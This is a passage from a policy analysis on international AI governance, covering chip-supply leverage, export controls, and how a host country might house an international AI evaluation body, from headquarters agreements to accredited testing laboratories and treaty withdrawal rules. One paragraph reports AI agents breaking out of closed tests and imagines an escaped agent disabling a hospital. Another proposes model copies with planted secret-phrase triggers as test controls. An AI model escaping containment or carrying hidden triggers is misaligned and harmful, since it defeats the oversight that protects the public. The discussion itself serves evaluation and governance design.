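Verification would be weakest at the start. The members would have to use satellite pictures, customs records and intelligence to detect a forbidden project in a country that had not agreed to anything. An embargo would then cut off the sales and service records that had given them some information. The self-defence clause would make this worse by giving governments the same reason as Iran to hide their sites.

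### How slowly a refusal works

Suppose the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips today and the number doubles every year. The stock would initially be growing at a rate of about 14 million chips a year. The table shows the effect, in millions of chips, of suppliers refusing to sell different things.

| Suppliers' action | Today | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| They keep selling as usual | 20.2 | 40.4 | 80.8 |
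| They stop selling machines, and factories continue at today's rate | 20.2 | 34.2 | 48.2 |
| They also stop servicing machines, and output halves after six months | 20.2 | 30.7 | 37.7 |
| They stop delivering finished AI chips | 20.2 | 20.2 | 20.2 |

If ASML sold no more machines, the world would still have more than twice today's computing power in two years, although 40% less than it would have otherwise. The reduction would probably be smaller than that, because factories would still be installing machines they had already received, TSMC could make AI chips on production lines that now make phone chips, and newer designs get more computing out of each wafer.

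Even if deliveries of finished chips stopped tomorrow, the existing 20.2 million could carry out 63 simultaneous training runs at the cap. If better algorithms halved the computation needed each year, two years from now the same chips could do what would take 80.8 million today.

A supplier that refuses to sell, on the other hand, loses money immediately. ASML would miss its sales targets within months, while the labs might not notice a shortage until the following year. That would give the labs' government time to force a reversal. Cutting off chips or memory would hurt the labs' plans much sooner, but Taiwan and South Korea, which could do this, are the suppliers that depend most on American military protection.

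### The case against using leverage

Leicht objects to the whole idea of steering American and Chinese AI development from outside. In this view, no American government will let another country dictate its AI policy, because AI matters too much strategically and resisting foreigners easily wins political support at home. Foreign regulation of American companies worked best when officials could settle it quietly, but political leaders now pay attention to both AI and technology regulation. Leicht expects the US government to help American companies whenever a European rule becomes really burdensome.

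Trying to use this leverage could also do harm. Leicht says AI safety advocates in the United States already have to deny that they want to import European rules. Advocates in middle powers appear to want to use their country's scarce bargaining power for a global cause, and so lose influence on matters where they could help, such as protecting people against criminals who use AI or dealing with lost jobs. Leicht accepts that chip-supplying countries have "real leverage" but thinks using it would be "economically suicidal". That is only a slight exaggeration for South Korea, where chips made up about a quarter of exports in 2025. Each member of a coalition would also have a strong reason to sell while the others held back.

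American law adds to the difficulty, because the foreign direct product rules let the US government require a licence for some goods made abroad with American technology or software. Brookings notes that these rules cover some foreign semiconductor equipment. They let Washington block Dutch sales to China, but not order ASML to sell to an American factory. If the Dutch refused to sell, Washington would have to respond in other ways, for instance by withholding the light sources that ASML gets from San Diego, which would stop ASML from making EUV machines for anyone.

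Retaliation can also hit a different industry. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister used a 1952 law to take control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner, because of fears that its chief executive was moving technology and production out of Europe. Within days China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, which package about 70% of its chips. The chips are simple and cost a few cents each, but cars contain hundreds of them and manufacturers must test replacements before using them. Honda cut production in North America, and European carmakers warned of stoppages.

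China began allowing exports again after Trump and Xi Jinping met at the end of October, and the Dutch minister suspended the order on 19 November. The company's Dutch and Chinese halves kept fighting. The dispute wasn't about AI, but it showed how quickly China could put pressure on the Netherlands through other countries' factories, and that the Netherlands had only limited influence over the settlement.

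Refusal also encourages buyers to find substitutes. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened controls on exports to South Korea of three chemicals used to make chips and screens. South Korean companies built up local production and found other sources, including a Belgian supplier with a Japanese parent, and their chip factories kept running. China has been trying to replace foreign chip equipment for years. Its engineers had reportedly built a prototype EUV machine by 2025, though it had not produced working chips. Belfield wrote in 2024 that Chinese self-sufficiency was years or even decades away. A wider refusal would give China more reason to spend as much as self-sufficiency requires.

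The suppliers also compete with one another. If South Korea withheld memory, Micron would take the orders, and if Taiwan put conditions on TSMC's chips, Samsung and Intel would offer theirs without conditions. Only ASML and its German suppliers have no competitor ready to replace them. TSMC has also been building factories in Arizona, and Taiwan's government can't stop the chips made there at its border.

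### What the suppliers could do together

Brookings makes the best case for collective action, although it stops well short of recommending threats. It argues that Europe, Japan and South Korea together have enough capital, technology and purchasing power to keep some control over their future in AI. Under its proposal, countries would get access to shared computing and technology in proportion to what they contributed, and major decisions would need a supermajority, so no single member could block them.

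Brookings expects the United States to push back even against this, perhaps with licence conditions on advanced chips, tariffs on semiconductors or pressure through security ties. It recommends that the coalition prepare by stockpiling chips, buying from more suppliers and making its software easy to move between cloud providers. The United States depends on foreign optics, wafers and memory just as its allies depend on American processors, and Brookings sees this as a reason for restraint on both sides. It says the allies should not treat their supply positions as "instruments of pressure".

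Leicht's objections are convincing against a plan to force the United States or China to stop, but much weaker against record-keeping under an agreement that both have already accepted. South Korea could report memory chip deliveries to an international registry without having to steer anyone's AI development, and its companies would lose no sales. Chatham House observes that countries can exercise power by governing access and managing dependencies as well as by leading technically. Under such an agreement, American export rules could even help, since licences that already require the name of a chip's user could also require its serial number.

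Acting together also reduces the rivalry between suppliers. Three companies make nearly all high-bandwidth memory, so one reporting rule agreed between Seoul and Washington would cover almost the whole market. A reporting duty would inconvenience customers, but it would give them less reason to look for substitutes than a refusal to sell, which can ruin a business. China might still retaliate if it thought the records were going to American intelligence, which is a reason to give China the same information.

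Non-frontier states still have no way to bring an unwilling superpower into an agreement. A shared condition on chip exports might bring one in if Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and Germany all adopted it and kept it in place for years. They currently have trouble agreeing with the United States on export rules unrelated to safety.

### The position at the end of 2026

American policy on chips is mainly about keeping them from China. A new Commerce Department rule, summarised in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, unless the customer is a qualifying company with American headquarters. They also need one to send chips to any data centre that they know will provide significant computing to companies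 based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. "Significant" means the equivalent of about 760 H100s or more, a tiny fraction of what a training run at a 10²⁷ cap needs. Data centres that were already providing that much have 90 days to get a licence.

The rule will give the US government a good deal of information about who uses AI chips in Southeast Asia. It is a working example of conditional chip sales, but the condition concerns the customer's nationality, so a data centre in Malaysia can comply without anyone testing the models trained there.

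US law may soon require location checks as well. The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism for detecting diversion within a year of the act's passage. In mid-November negotiators were still discussing it as part of the annual defence bill. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), a blog post by a writer without legal training, points out that the version a House committee passed in March treats on-site audits as only one option among several. That version also calls the audits "periodic", which would let the owner of smuggled chips prepare for a visit. Random inspections, which are sometimes used at nuclear plants, would work better. The location data would go to American officials, and other countries would have to negotiate for a share of it.

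The Netherlands and the United States openly disagree over the MATCH Act. The bill would restrict immersion DUV machines and support for those already in China, and would give allies 150 days to align their own controls (EconoTimes, *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access*, 2026). The Dutch government told Politico that this was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 18 November 2026). It objected to both the infringement on sovereignty and the cost to ASML (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026). Congress may not take up the bill again until next year (IO+, *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027*, 2026).

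Pax Silica, the American-led group on AI supply chains, would be the natural place for suppliers to agree on shared records. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* reports that by August it had 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan, but its commitments were not binding and it had few concrete results. The group's founding *Pax Silica Declaration* says that trustworthy AI systems are "essential to safeguarding our mutual security and prosperity". The State Department's draft letter against joining rival initiatives could be an obstacle, because its phrase "duplicative initiatives" is broad enough to cover groups with no connection to China, as Brookings points out.

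Ten governments signed another text, the San Francisco Declaration, on 15 November. It sets up five working groups, including one on technology security. Of the five main suppliers outside the United States, only Japan and South Korea signed, according to the list in Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) reports that the declaration imposes no immediate trade restrictions. Singapore also signed, and the next day the Commerce Department filed the rule that requires licences for chips going there.

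No supplier government appears to have made sales of chips, machines or materials conditional on AI safety checks. The closest thing to a shared record of shipments is a Pax Silica pilot in Panama, which would verify cargo cryptographically and compare manifests with customs declarations. Proposed American funding for the pilot is up to $50 million. Bean thinks such tracking could help enforce export controls on AI chips. The same data could also help verifiers count the chips. As of 17 November, Bureaucracy Times had been unable to confirm that anyone had won the contract for the pilot.

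## Hosting an international evaluation body

Records of chip shipments, shared test results and inspection reports must be held by an organization that rival governments can accept. An international body could hold them, and the September 2026 Call asks UN members to explore creating one. The host country wouldn't need to be good at AI, but it would need to offer land, money and a legal system that doesn't interfere with the body's work.

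### What the host signs

The host and the organisation sign a headquarters agreement, a treaty that limits what the host may do to the organisation on the host's own soil. The IAEA signed one with Austria in 1957. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks that its members have given up such weapons, has one with the Netherlands. The usual terms are:

- The host's police and courts stay out of the premises unless the head of the organisation lets them in.
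- Nobody may search or seize the archives.
- Nobody may sue or prosecute staff over their official work.
- The host promptly gives visas to staff and delegates from every member state, including states it is quarrelling with.
- The organisation pays no tax and may send encrypted messages.

An AI evaluation body's archives would include secret test questions and perhaps the weights of unreleased models. Dutch immunity would keep Dutch police away from these files, but it would offer less protection if the body stored them on an American company's cloud. Under the 2018 CLOUD Act, US authorities can demand data that American companies hold abroad, and the body would then have to plead its immunity in an American court. It would therefore be safer for the body to store the files on its own machines.

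Those machines are affordable. A thousand H100s would cost about $30 million and draw about a megawatt. If the body replaced them every four years and employed 150 people at $400,000 each, including overheads, it would spend about $67 million a year. Thirty member states could pay for that with a little over $2 million each. The OPCW, which has about 500 staff, spends roughly €80 million a year.

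Hosts usually subsidise the premises. Austria built the Vienna International Centre, which houses the IAEA and several UN offices, and charges a rent of one schilling (now seven cents) a year. In return, Vienna gets thousands of well-paid residents, larger embassies and regular conferences. An AI body would also bring evaluators whom local universities could learn from. The host gets no extra vote, but its diplomats learn of developments early.

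The host also gives up some of its power to enforce its own labour law. In 2015 a court in The Hague ordered the European Patent Organisation, which has a large office nearby, to let trade unions contact its staff and to bargain with them. The Dutch Supreme Court overturned the order in 2017 because the organisation had immunity. Employees who would have won under Dutch labour law had to use the organisation's own complaints system.

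An AI evaluation body's immunity could also put bystanders at risk. Agents have already broken out of closed tests at OpenAI and Anthropic. If one escaped from a test in Vienna and disabled a nearby hospital, the Austrian police would need the director's permission to enter the body's building and shut the agent down, and the hospital might have nobody to sue. Headquarters agreements often presume consent to enter during a fire. A host should insist that its agreement also presume consent when a model escapes, and that the body carry insurance.

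The host state remains responsible for physical protection. In April 2018 Dutch intelligence officers caught four Russian military agents in a car park next to the OPCW with equipment for breaking into its wireless network, and the Dutch government expelled them. A building that held unreleased frontier models would attract far more such attempts. Austria would need to strengthen its defences against espionage, because for decades its law punished spying only when it harmed Austria.

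### Pressure from outside

A headquarters agreement binds only the host and the organisation, so it offers little protection against sanctions by other countries. By the end of 2025 the United States, which is not a member of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, had sanctioned eleven of the court's judges and prosecutors, mostly over cases concerning Israel and Afghanistan. The Dutch government could guarantee that they kept their offices but could not make banks and technology companies serve them. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the court, described losing accounts with American firms, and some European banks also turned sanctioned staff away because the banks do business in dollars. The court decided to replace its Microsoft office software with a German alternative.

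An AI evaluation body would have a harder time, since it couldn't replace the American models it exists to test. The American order of June 2026 cut off foreign users' access to two Anthropic models. A body in Vienna with staff from thirty countries would have lost both overnight, and Austria could have done nothing about it. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames blunt measures like this order on the lack of a trusted, standardised American process for judging a model's security risks. Before relying on American models, the body would need a standing licence that an emergency order doesn't cancel.

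Other states can also refuse visas. From 2021, Syria refused a visa to the lead expert of an OPCW team investigating gaps in Syria's chemical weapons declaration, which delayed the next round of talks by well over a year. The expert's right to live and work in The Hague did not give access to the evidence in Syria.

Host countries differ in whether they admit visitors they object to. In February 2023, Austria admitted Russian parliamentarians under EU sanctions to a meeting in Vienna of the OSCE, a European security organisation based there. Many other countries objected, and Austria cited its duties as host. In August 2025, the United States denied or revoked visas for the Palestinian president, Mahmoud Abbas, and about 80 other officials before the UN General Assembly in New York, despite its headquarters agreement with the UN. Chinese evaluators would probably prefer a body based in Vienna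 to one based in New York.

### A central agency

The institution that the Call asks states to explore would be a central agency, and outsiders would need to be able to check its rules. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that such rules are possible for both the development and the release of frontier models, with independent audits. That claim is reasonable for limits such as promised tests, because an auditor can already check whether a company carried them out. It is premature for limits that depend on knowing what a data centre's chips computed, which an auditor can't yet confirm from the equipment.

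Belfield, who proposed the Secure Chips Agreement, gives the agency a more modest task. Each country would regulate its own labs, for example by requiring approval before training or release and regular reports from data centres. The international agency would make these national systems consistent and monitor them. It would mostly inspect regulators, which is less intrusive than inspecting labs and needs fewer experts. But the United States has no compulsory testing regime for such an agency to inspect.

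A central agency would get its powers from a treaty, so it wouldn't have to rely on companies' voluntary cooperation. It could also keep one set of records and issue one finding. However, it would take years to negotiate, and a powerful member that disliked its work could campaign to remove its head. In 2002 the United States campaigned against José Bustani, the Brazilian head of the OPCW, and the members dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. A tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him damages, but he didn't get his job back.

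### A network of national institutes

Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, supports the Call's demands for testing and independent evaluation but doubts that a new international institution is the way to meet them. He worries that governments depend on a few companies for the evidence they need to regulate those companies, and he thinks the remedy is to build expertise in many places and connect it. By his count, more than 30 countries had signed the Call by mid-October.

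His model is the internet, which no single organisation runs. One organisation develops its technical standards, regional registries hand out IP addresses, and another body coordinates identifiers such as domain names. His best example is security. In 1988 the Morris worm, a self-copying program, disrupted much of the early internet, and the response was chaotic. An American coordination centre followed, but instead of it growing into a world authority, similar teams formed in other countries and industries. In 1990 they set up a forum, FIRST, to exchange what they learned.

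For AI, Komaitis wants the institutes to be connected by common standards, trusted ways to share sensitive information, accreditation of institutes that can handle frontier systems securely, and controlled access to models. Tests in London and Nairobi should then be comparable, and a flaw found in one country should quickly become known in the others. The Network's joint exercises are an early version of this.

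The comparison does not hold for incentives. An internet provider that ignored the common standards would cut itself off from everyone else, whereas a frontier lab loses very little by ignoring an institute in Nairobi. The security teams in FIRST also generally share the goal of stopping the attack, but in verification one of the parties may be hiding something. Komaitis himself notes that AI is far more concentrated than the internet was.

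National institutes also lack the legal protection of an international body. Their staff answer to ministers, and national courts and intelligence services can reach their files. A Chinese lab that would be unlikely to lend a model to the British AI Security Institute might lend one to an organisation in Vienna whose archives are legally inviolable.

A central body would also have to grant the accreditation and withdraw it from any institute that leaked, even if this took only twenty people. *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a 2025 proposal, goes much further in mixing the two designs. It would require audits of models, information security and company governance above a compute threshold, and would let an international network of safety institutes pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Today's institutes couldn't use that power until each member state passed a law. Britain's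 institute, for example, can't even require a company to hand over a model.

### Accredited laboratories

The OPCW shows how a small central body can rely on laboratories in many countries without having to trust any single one. Its inspectors collect and seal samples, and the inspected state may keep a portion of each. When samples need off-site analysis, the OPCW's laboratory near The Hague divides them and sends portions, along with control samples of known composition, to at least two designated laboratories in different countries. The laboratories analyze them separately, and the OPCW compares the results.

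To earn a designation, a laboratory needs a recognised quality certificate and at least two As and a B in its three latest proficiency tests, which the OPCW holds about twice a year. In each test, the laboratory receives samples that may contain traces of a few relevant chemicals among many irrelevant ones, and it has fifteen days to identify the relevant ones and document the evidence. A perfect answer earns an A. A laboratory that reports a chemical that isn't there fails, however well it did otherwise. A designated laboratory can lose its status after a bad result.

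The University of Helsinki's laboratory, VERIFIN, grew out of a project that Finland began in 1973, twenty years before the Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature. Finnish chemists published handbooks of methods for detecting chemical warfare agents and gave them to the negotiators in Geneva. Switzerland's laboratory at Spiez belongs to its civil protection office, and Singapore's belongs to DSO, a defence research organisation. None of these countries has chemical weapons. American, Chinese and Russian laboratories have earned designations by passing the same tests.

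The system also survived a political attack. After a nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in Salisbury in 2018, designated laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the poison. The Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, then announced that Spiez had found BZ, an incapacitating chemical that Western armies had once stocked. Spiez was also where the four Russians in the car park had planned to go next. The OPCW replied that its own laboratory had put a chemical used to make BZ in a control sample to check the quality of the work, so Spiez was supposed to find it. The OPCW could answer within days because it knew what it had put in each sample.

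An AI version could use models with public weights. The central body might send each laboratory eight copies of one model, some with a planted weakness, such as a skill the model shows only when given a secret phrase. A laboratory that guessed would have a 1 in 256 chance of sorting all eight correctly. A laboratory that reports a weakness in an unaltered copy should fail, as in chemistry, because an unfounded accusation against an American or Chinese company could end an agreement.

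Splitting a sample between laboratories is easier with model weights than with soil, because copies of the weights are identical, can be checked with a cryptographic hash, and do not degrade in transit. The control sample is harder to imitate, because a good evaluator would recognise a frontier model within minutes by what it can do. Evaluators also lack a complete list of dangerous abilities comparable to chemists' reference library of known compounds. A laboratory could therefore find every weakness planted in its tests and still miss a kind that the test designers had not thought of.

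Each copy of the model also increases the risk of theft. If each of four laboratories had a 2% chance a year of having the weights stolen, the chance of at least one theft would be almost 8% a year. It would be better to keep the model in one guarded building and let the laboratories send their tests there. The host would then need a small staff to run the building, and most of the expertise could stay in Helsinki, Singapore and Nairobi.

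Hosting an international evaluation body looks like the best use of non-frontier states' resources. Two laboratories that each miss a hidden ability one time in five would both miss it only one time in twenty-five if their errors were independent. If they used the same tests and software, the second laboratory would add very little. The central body would therefore have to fund different tests and software, even though this makes results harder to compare.

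### The treaty with two deciding seats

Countries without frontier labs have a much smaller part in the most detailed draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty is meant to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that considers such AI likely to cause human extinction.

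The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that governs the agreement, and a technical body would coordinate verification. The council could expand. According to the draft's commentary, states with significant power or "specific leverage over AI development" might get seats, but a small council is preferable because few parties would have to agree when a rule needs changing. The commentary also supports independent checks by the United States and China, each of which must be satisfied by its own evidence.

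Algorithms improve quickly, so a limit that needed 190 signatures to change would be out of date almost as soon as it was signed. By the draft's estimate, an American pause alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries without wider enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. The two governments therefore have to agree first, and they are very unlikely to accept being outvoted on the limit by countries with no frontier labs.

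The limits are much lower than the compute cap of 10²⁷ operations, and they reach into almost every country:

- Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations.
- Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring.
- Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, together they would reach the lower limit in 18 days and the upper one in about five years. A university in Nairobi or Oslo with 32 such chips would have to register them and admit inspectors, under rules that neither Kenya nor Norway had a vote on. Most countries would participate mainly by being inspected. Those that refused to join could face sanctions, and the draft also provides for disrupting dangerous projects if necessary.

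But the halt works only if it covers every country, so the two powers would need the others to take part. The United States and the Soviet Union were in a similar position when they drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s. In return for giving up nuclear weapons, other states got access to peaceful nuclear technology, a promise of disarmament talks, and a conference after 25 years to decide whether the treaty should continue. They did get the disarmament promise written into the treaty, though its results have disappointed them.

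Countries without frontier labs could set conditions before they sign. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea have a claim to seats on the council because of their supply chains. Smaller countries could ask for access to inspection findings, places on the technical body's staff, and its headquarters. A neutral headquarters would be useful because the council has only two members and neither can outvote the other, the same problem that paralysed the armistice commission in Korea. A technical body with its own director could at least publish the measurements during a deadlock.

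The OPCW's Executive Council offers a middle way. It has 41 members from all regions, with some seats reserved for countries with large chemical industries, and it decides substantive matters by a two-thirds majority. In practice, the United States and China always have seats, but neither has a veto. They might accept a similar arrangement for standards and budgets while keeping decisions about the limits to themselves.

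### When a frontier state stays out or leaves

In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations. Any country that offers to host an international AI evaluation body has to consider what would remain of it without US participation.

| Design | A frontier state never joins | A frontier state withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| Central agency | It can inspect its members and any foreign labs' data centres on their soil. It sees the missing state's own sites only from outside. | Inspectors have to leave, and the agency loses that state's contribution. |
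| Network of institutes | It continues, with whatever access companies choose to give. | It loses one institute's staff and contacts. |
| Accredited laboratories | They can test any model that someone submits, and any with public weights. | Official samples stop coming. Companies might still send some. |
| Two-power council | There is no agreement. | The other power has little reason to stay bound. |

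The network would be least affected by the absence of the United States and China, partly because it relies on them least. China has never been a member, and the United States took no part in two of the three joint exercises. A central agency would be most affected. On the UN's usual scale the United States pays 22%, which would be about $15 million of the $67 million budget above. Other members could cover that, but they couldn't give the agency the right to enter data centres in the United States.

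Laboratories can sometimes test evidence from a country that hasn't joined the relevant agreement. Syria was not yet bound by the Chemical Weapons Convention when rockets carrying sarin hit the Damascus suburbs in August 2013. UN inspectors collected samples there with the government's consent, and laboratories in Finland, Germany, Sweden and Switzerland analysed them. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so a laboratory in Singapore could test those models even if China had refused to sign an agreement on evaluations.

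The treaty determines how a state may leave. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined how comparable agreements end, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris climate agreement. None of them sets conditions under which the whole treaty lapses, and they mainly cover withdrawal by a single state. If a treaty has no exit clause, international law generally doesn't let a state leave unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. A fundamental change of circumstances can excuse withdrawal in narrow cases. Finke finds it hard to predict which cases would qualify, but says one likely example is an outsider gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the members.

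A right to leave makes it easier for states to join a treaty, but they can dispute the terms of withdrawal. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires a state that withdraws to give three months' notice and explain the extraordinary events behind its decision. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it one day before it took effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and that only the one remaining day of notice applied. The UN still doesn't recognise the withdrawal, but this hasn't brought inspectors back.

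Finke recommends a four-month notice period for an AI agreement because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. If an outsider began building one, members should be free to respond before it was ready. Of 86 international agreements in an earlier study, 28% had shorter notice periods.

This reasoning serves the interests of the countries that would be racing. Countries without frontier labs gain nothing from a quick exit and would want more time to prepare. With 320,000 H100s, a departing state would need another 90 days after the notice expired to complete a training run at a cap of 10²⁷ operations, so the others would have about seven months in all. With ten times as many chips, it would need nine days. As chip stocks grow, the notice period becomes nearly all the warning other countries get. A one-year notice period would be better for everyone else,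 but a frontier state in a hurry would be more tempted to break it.

The headquarters agreement should also cover the records the body holds on a member that leaves. The departing state will want its companies' model weights erased, and the body should agree, because otherwise no lab would lend it a model. The body should keep the models' fingerprints, the scores and the inspection reports, which others will need to work out what the departing state is doing.

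### Who has actually offered

Austria has made the clearest bid. On 28 October 2026, Chancellor Christian Stocker proposed bringing a UN centre for AI to Vienna (Frings, *Kanzler möchte KI-Zentrum der UNO nach Wien holen*, 2026). Austria has also won a seat on the UN Security Council, which puts it in a good position to lobby. Vindobona's *Austria and AI Governance* (2026) reports that the government wants Vienna to become a global hub for AI regulation and security research. Geoffrey Hinton, whose Nobel Prize-winning work led to today's AI, supports the plan because he thinks the risks are too great for any one country to manage, according to News.at's *Warum ausgerechnet KI-Pionier Geoffrey Hinton Österreichs Plan für Wien unterstützt* (2026).

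The opposition Greens like the idea, but their press release, *Erst nationale Pflicht durch KI-Behörde erfüllen, bevor man von internationaler Kür träumt* (Grüne, 2026), points out that the government is more than a year late in setting up the national AI supervision that EU law requires. The delay is embarrassing, but a host country doesn't need to be a good regulator. The larger obstacle is that the UN has not decided to create the centre that Austria wants to host.

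A March 2026 paper from Chatham House argues that the political economy of AI makes global coordination close to impossible for now, and that governments should prepare to act after an AI-driven crisis. A host country could do much of this preparation alone. Austria, for example, could draft the headquarters agreement, reserve a secure building and buy the first few hundred chips, so that the body could open within weeks of a decision to create it.

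Britain has offered expertise and a forum, the G20, which it chairs in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the group to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails, one of which is that independent experts can check how developers manage risks. It also opens the AI Security Institute's expertise to other countries and promises details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami, but it doesn't offer to host an agency. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Burnham has admitted the world can't wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027.

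*Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burnham presents Britain as an honest broker. China will be hard to convince of that, given how closely British and American intelligence work together. One advantage of the G20 is that the United States and China both belong to it, whereas neither the Call nor the Paris declaration includes both. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that Britain can use the presidency to lead on guardrails but needs the support of both powers. In 2025 the United States boycotted the G20 summit in Johannesburg, and the other leaders adopted a declaration without it. A compact on frontier AI adopted without the United States would be worth much less than one that included it.

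If the major powers hold back, Britain could still organise other countries. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) says middle powers increasingly recognise that they need to cooperate, and urges Britain to help. Britain already coordinates the Network, so a small accreditation secretariat in London would be a natural next step, though nobody in government appears to have proposed one.

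Switzerland, Canada and Singapore are other possible hosts, though none appears to have offered a headquarters for an AI body. Switzerland will host the next summit in the AI series that began at Bletchley Park in 2023. A summit does not create a permanent institution, but Geneva has what one would need, including a Swiss foundation that gives international organisations interest-free loans for buildings. Canada hosts the UN's civil aviation agency in Montreal. Singapore has a designated chemical laboratory and long experience hosting both American and Chinese delegations.

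Norway will chair the Nordic-Baltic Eight, a diplomatic forum, in 2027. Six of the eight countries had joined the Call when Norway and Finland launched it, so the forum's members could agree on a joint bid or divide the work, with the vault in one country and a testing laboratory in another. This too is only a possibility, and it would need a government willing to pay for the vault.
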